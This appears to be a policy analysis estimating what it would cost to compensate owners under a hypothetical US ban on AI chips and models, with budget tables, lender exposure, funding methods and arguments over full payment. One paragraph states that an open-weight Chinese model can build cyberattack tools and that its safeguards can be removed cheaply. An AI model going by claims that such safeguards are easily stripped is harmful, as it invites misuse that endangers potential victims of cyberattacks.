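The report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one,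 so there is no licence to cancel, no fee to refund and no sales record to lead officials to other users.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report as warning that removing such models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, the chairs apply that warning to foreign technology in general, citing Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones. They say replacing AI models "can take months of work", but that tracing them is far harder than finding equipment, because people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products.

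Switching away from a banned model within months seems realistic for a company that knows which models it uses. Anthropic gave customers two months' notice before it shut down Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to dates listed by oaoage. Switching takes longer if a company has trained an open model further on its own data, because it must repeat that training on the replacement. It takes longest if the company doesn't know that a supplier's software contains a banned model. The chairs recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product, which would help such companies find out.

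After years of warnings about Huawei and ZTE, Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove and replace their equipment in American networks. A payment for replacing AI models could likewise cover the cost of the work but not the value of the old model, which the company got for free. The total could reach billions even if no single company needed years to switch models. If, hypothetically, 10,000 companies each needed two engineers for six months, at $20,000 a month per engineer, the bill would be $2.4 billion.

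Payments for giving up models would mostly go to businesses that want to obey the law. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. Anyone with the Zhipu model's weights can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. Paying an American developer to delete a private model of similar ability would therefore do little to keep that ability away from criminals. Officials should check whether comparable models are already free to download before they agree on a price.

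## Estimating the bill and deciding who pays

The United States would face by far the largest compensation bill, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Buying every banned chip and paying for the losses that followed might cost $380 billion to $1.9 trillion. Paying only for lost use might cost $17 billion to $520 billion. Both ranges depend on rough assumptions, so they are most useful for showing which decisions change the total.

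### How much computing there is to buy

Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That puts the world total at around 20 million H100 equivalents. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent of world capacity, up from 63 percent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

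Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If it grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 in 2026, the world would end the year with 50 to 66 million H100-equivalents.

These figures were not compiled for paying compensation. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, some of the computing capacity attributed to a technology company may belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for a loan. The figures also leave out unsold chips and do not show which country a chip is in. The budget below assumes that an American scheme would cover 70 percent of world capacity, which is less than American companies own, because they keep some of it abroad.

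Frontier developers use only a minority of these chips. In December 2025 the five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total, ranging from 615,000 at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Buying only those chips would cut the bill by about two-thirds. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so without other controls they could rent from someone else.

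### A budget for the United States

Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of capacity. The B200 price in the draft schedule equals about $20,000 per H100-equivalent. Google and Amazon designed most of the other chips, which cost them far less. In the low estimate, owners receive their depreciated costs. In the middle estimate, they receive the resale price for Nvidia chips and the production cost for the rest. In the high estimate, they receive the Nvidia price for everything, which Google could demand now that it sells its chips to other companies.

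| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity, end of 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 50 million | 60 million | 66 million |
| Covered by the American scheme | 35 million | 42 million | 46 million |
| Price per H100-equivalent, Nvidia (60 percent) | $9,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Price per H100-equivalent, other (40 percent) | $3,500 | $4,400 | $20,000 |
| Payment for installed chips | $240 billion | $580 billion | $920 billion |

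Nvidia's sales provide a check on the middle estimate. The company earned $263.5 billion from AI computing between February 2022 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its total revenue doubled over the next year, so it probably sold about $285 billion more by October 2026. Seventy percent of the combined sum is about $385 billion, but the middle estimate includes about $500 billion for Nvidia chips because B200s now resell for more than they cost. Refusing to pay more than the original price would therefore save around $120 billion.

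The full budget, in billions of dollars, adds the other losses:

| | Buying all chips: low | Middle | High | Lost use only: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips, or their lost use | 240 | 580 | 920 | 10 | 85 | 275 |
| Unsold stock and orders | 30 | 70 | 140 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Buildings, leases and power contracts | 100 | 215 | 430 | 0 | 30 | 115 |
| Models | 5 | 30 | 100 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
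| Suppliers' lost business | 0 | 65 | 260 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Staff and administration | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| **Total** | **380** | **970** | **1,875** | **17** | **145** | **520** |

In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research, including training, and serving users. If the other four developers did the same, frontier research took about 15 percent of world computing capacity. The middle estimate for lost use assumes that chips lose that share of their value. The loss could be closer to 5 percent if other customers quickly rented the freed chips, or 30 percent if the extra supply pushed down rents for everyone.

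**Stock and orders.** Nvidia had promised its suppliers $279 billion for parts and factory capacity, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If the government bought all chips, it might have to pay 10, 25 or 50 percent of that sum for work already done. If chips stayed in use, Nvidia could still sell most of its stock, so the estimates fall to 0, 5 and 10 percent.

**Buildings and power.** Google spends about 65 percent of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking and 35 percent on data centres, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that ratio, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have put very roughly $400 billion into American data centres since 2024. The purchase estimates assume that these buildings would lose 10, 25 or 50 percent of their value without chips. The estimates also include 5, 10 or 20 percent of the $1.14 trillion in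 leases that large technology companies have signed but not yet started. If the chips stayed in place, only some of those leases would need compensation.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Scaling that up to all five developers suggests about $90 billion a year for research. Compensating them for unfinished model training runs would cost $2 billion, $5 billion or $10 billion, if the runs were worth one, three or six weeks of that spending. The purchase design costs more because existing models would lose the chips they run on. That design's figures for lost income are placeholders until officials can see audited accounts.

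The Dutch paid nothing to the businesses that depended on mink farms, so the low estimates for suppliers are zero. Compensating Nvidia for three months of profit at its latest rate would cost $65 billion, and for a full year about $260 billion.

Paying 20,000 researchers and other workers $300,000 each for a year would cost $6 billion. Collecting and checking about 20 million physical chips might cost another $4 billion, at $200 each. These administrative costs would be a much smaller share of the total than in Australia's gun buyback, because a chip is worth far more than a rifle.

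These totals are far larger than those of earlier buybacks. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The entire tobacco buyout cost $10.1 billion, not adjusted for inflation, which equals about eight days of Nvidia's revenue. The middle estimate for buying all chips is nearly 100 times the cost of the tobacco buyout, and about a third more than the $720 billion to $740 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026.

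Neither total includes what users would lose. OpenAI alone serves around one billion people, and buying all the chips would end most such services in the United States. The lost-use design would keep those services running and, in the middle estimate, would cost about a seventh as much.

### What lenders could claim

Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). More than $1.1 trillion of public debt was outstanding. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the $599 billion estimate uses a different definition and that the Fed's figure excludes some private placements.

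Seven large technology companies had also made over $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt. Cape Fear Advisors divided these into $1.14 trillion of future leases, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion of guarantees for other companies. Adding them to the compensation bill would overstate it, because the total includes payments due over decades at face value, and one company's order is often another's expected sale. If a law cancelled an order, the government would owe the supplier only for work already done.

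Such commitments can also grow quickly before a reference date. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $707 billion of supply, energy and content contracts in mid-2026, and by the end of September it reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments. The two figures may not cover exactly the same contracts, but a government that waited a quarter to set its reference date could face much larger claims.

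Debt also decides who bears the loss when compensation is incomplete. Developers typically borrow 70 percent or more of a data centre's cost, according to Tunguz (2026), in *Concrete, Silicon, & Leverage*. Suppose one cost $10 billion, of which the owner borrowed $7 billion:

| Value left after the ban, including compensation | Lender receives | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
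| $8.5 billion | $7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $7 billion | $7 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |

A 15 percent loss costs this owner half its investment, while a company that had paid in cash would lose only 15 percent. If the value falls below $7 billion, the lender starts to lose money too. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold much of the riskier debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that investors may sell more heavily in a downturn because they can't tell where the risks lie.

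A government might therefore pay more than fairness requires in order to prevent a financial crisis. But emergency loans to banks and insurers would address that danger more directly, without also protecting the shareholders of every data centre.

Guarantees complicate the claims further. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio, payable if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that chip makers also often promise a minimum resale value for chips that secure a loan. If that minimum were $20,000 and the government paid $15,000 for the chip, the maker could owe the other $5,000. A ban that undercompensates Nvidia's customers could therefore cost Nvidia money. The law should state whether a loss caused by the ban triggers these guarantees, and deduct anything the guarantor pays from the compensation so that the lender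 does not collect twice.

### Four ways to raise the money

The table applies four funding methods to the middle estimates. It assumes that the government borrows at 4.5 percent, charges the industry 5 percent on a loan, and can levy about $13 trillion of yearly taxable income:

| Source | Lost use, $145 billion | Buying all chips, $970 billion |
|---|---|---|
| General borrowing | $6.5 billion a year in interest | $44 billion a year in interest |
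| One-year levy on personal income | 1.1 percentage points | 7.5 percentage points |
| Industry levy over ten years, without interest | $14.5 billion a year | $97 billion a year |
| Loan repaid by the industry over 30 years | $9.4 billion a year | $63 billion a year |

General taxes are a natural source of money if the ban protects everyone from a dangerous technology, and that source will still exist after the ban. The objection is that people who never owned AI shares would be paying the shareholders of some of the world's richest companies. The government would get some of the money back, because a company that had already deducted the full cost of its chips would normally owe tax on the payment. At the 21 percent federal rate, that could return about $120 billion of the $580 billion for chips.

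The government could pay for compensation with a temporary levy on the public, as Australia did when it raised its Medicare levy by only 0.2 percentage points for one year. An American levy of that size would raise about $26 billion. That would cover the bill for lost use if that bill is low, but it is less than 3 percent of the middle estimate for buying all the chips. A named levy also makes the cost visible to the public, which may help if the ban is popular and hurt if it is not.

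A levy on the AI industry would charge the companies that created the problem the ban addresses, but those companies would also receive most of the compensation. If each company's levy equalled its payment, the government would in effect be taking the chips without compensation. A levy based on sales, like the tobacco levy, could transfer money from companies that bought fewer chips to those that bought more. Suppose two companies have equal sales, but one surrenders $80 billion of chips and the other $20 billion. If each pays $50 billion to fund full compensation, the second in effect gives the first $30 billion.

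The companies made to pay would also need to survive. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips, so they would receive little under a purchase scheme while losing much of their business. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have other income, but heavy investment has left them little spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment) fell 70 percent in a year to about $62 billion. The yearly payments on a $970 billion loan would use up all of it. A ban would ease the shortage by ending much of the investment. Cancelling a third of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 would free more than $240 billion a year, though they would also earn less from AI.

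**A loan repaid by firms that stay in business** suits the lost-use design, because chip owners would keep earning money from permitted work, as the remaining Pacific trawlers did from fishing. Some would gain from the ban, since older chips and models would face fewer new competitors. A fee of about 3 cents for each hour of H100-equivalent computing would repay $145 billion over 30 years if the 42 million H100-equivalents stayed in use 80 percent of the time. That is just over 1 percent of the $2.74 hourly rent for an H100 in October. The fee would have to change with capacity as older chips left use, and taxpayers would owe the rest of the loan if a stricter ban later closed the data centres.

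### Sharing the cost between countries

If every country paid for the chips on its own territory, the United States would carry most of the cost of an international ban. Suppose the worldwide bill were $1 trillion:

| Method of sharing | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| By covered chips | $700 billion | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| By size of economy | $260 billion | $170 billion | $570 billion |

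American negotiators could argue that other countries would enjoy the same protection, so they should pay according to their means. Those countries could reply that American investors had expected most of the profits and should bear the losses. A poor country with no frontier developer would have an especially good case for refusing to compensate Google. If countries paid in proportion to the size of their economies, China would have to pay more than three times what its own chips were worth, and most of that money would go to American companies. The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept those terms.

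A more realistic agreement might leave compensation for chips to each country and share the cost of inspections. Countries could also contribute to a fund for places such as Taiwan that would lose a large export industry. For an American company's data centre abroad, the agreement would have to specify whether the host or the owner's home country pays. The host can enforce the surrender of the chips, but if it paid, most of the compensation would go to foreign shareholders.

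### The dispute over full payment

Supporters of full payment argue that owners bought their chips lawfully, so if the public wants the chips gone for its own safety, the public should bear the cost rather than a small group of companies and their lenders. Full payment also gives owners less reason to hide chips, sue or lobby against the ban, and may bring the ban into force sooner.

That speed could save the government a lot of money. In the middle estimate, paying the full listed price for chips costs $174 billion more than paying 70 percent. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If they spent 65 percent of that on servers and networking, as Google did, they added about $137 billion of equipment. At a 70 percent rate, each quarter of delay at that pace would add $96 billion to the government's bill. Full payment would be cheaper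 if it brought the ban forward by five or six months. It would probably have to save more time than that, because some of the equipment is abroad or has nothing to do with AI.

Opponents of full payment object that it gives the most money to the companies that built the fastest. These companies invested despite public warnings and calls for a ban, so they should bear the risk as other investors do. Full payment would also lead investors in the next dangerous technology to expect the government to cover their losses.

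The compensation rate can determine whether a company invests. Suppose a company is considering spending $100 on equipment that will earn a $10 profit unless a ban arrives first, which has a 20 percent chance. With full compensation, the expected profit is $8. With 70 percent compensation, it falls to $2, and with 50 percent the company expects to lose $2 and does not buy. Fishing buybacks have the same anticipation problem, but with far less money at stake. Fitzgerald thinks that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta will probably invest $1 trillion in 2027 unless something slows the market.

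B200 rents kept rising after the superintelligence bill of September 2026, which both supporters and opponents of compensation could cite. Buyers may have thought a ban very unlikely, in which case they did not knowingly gamble on a bailout and the case for paying them is stronger. Or they may have expected generous compensation, which would weaken the case. Rising rents fit both explanations, but the first seems more likely because the bill's summary included no compensation for owners.

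### Caps, cut-off dates and discounts

A government could combine parts of both positions. The table applies several rules to the $580 billion middle estimate for installed chips:

| Rule | Payment for chips | Who bears most of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Full listed price | $580 billion | Nobody |
| 15 percent deduction, as for Dutch mink farms | $493 billion | Owners with large loans |
| Half price for chips under three months old | $510 billion | Companies that bought most recently |
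| Full price for an owner's first $1 billion, 70 percent above that | $423 billion | The largest companies |
| Fixed fund of $400 billion, shared among all claims | $400 billion | Every owner, by an amount unknown in advance |

The third rule assumes that capacity triples each year, so chips less than three months old make up about 24 percent of the total. The fourth assumes that 90 percent of the chips' value lies above the $1 billion threshold.

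A cut-off date answers the complaint about reckless investment most directly, because it reduces payments only for recent purchases. It works best if the government announces it early. A legislature still debating a ban could give buyers fair warning by declaring that, if the ban passed, the government would pay half price for chips bought from that day on. The drawback is that the newest chips are usually the most powerful, and their owners would have the most to gain by hiding or exporting them.

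The buyback needs owners' cooperation. If they hid 1 percent of the chips in the middle estimate, 420,000 H100-equivalents would be missing. A discount for large owners carries less of this risk than a uniform one, since officials can easily find large data centres. Large owners would instead fight the discount in court and in the legislature. To stop them avoiding the discount by dividing their chips among subsidiaries, the law should count all companies under common control as one owner.

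A fixed fund protects taxpayers best but discourages owners from cooperating the most, because they could not know what they would receive until everyone had claimed, and each newly discovered chip would reduce everyone else's payment. If the government needs a firm spending limit, it could set the listed prices low enough to stay within its budget and pay owners any surplus as a bonus at the end.

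The US Constitution limits how much the government can discount its payments. Courts normally require it to pay fair market value for property it physically takes, so owners who surrendered chips at 70 percent could sue for the rest. The government would have more freedom if it left the chips in place and restricted their use, because courts do not treat every loss from regulation as a taking. It could then offer full payment for lost use to owners who registered their chips by the deadline and gave up their right to sue, and a lower rate to everyone else.
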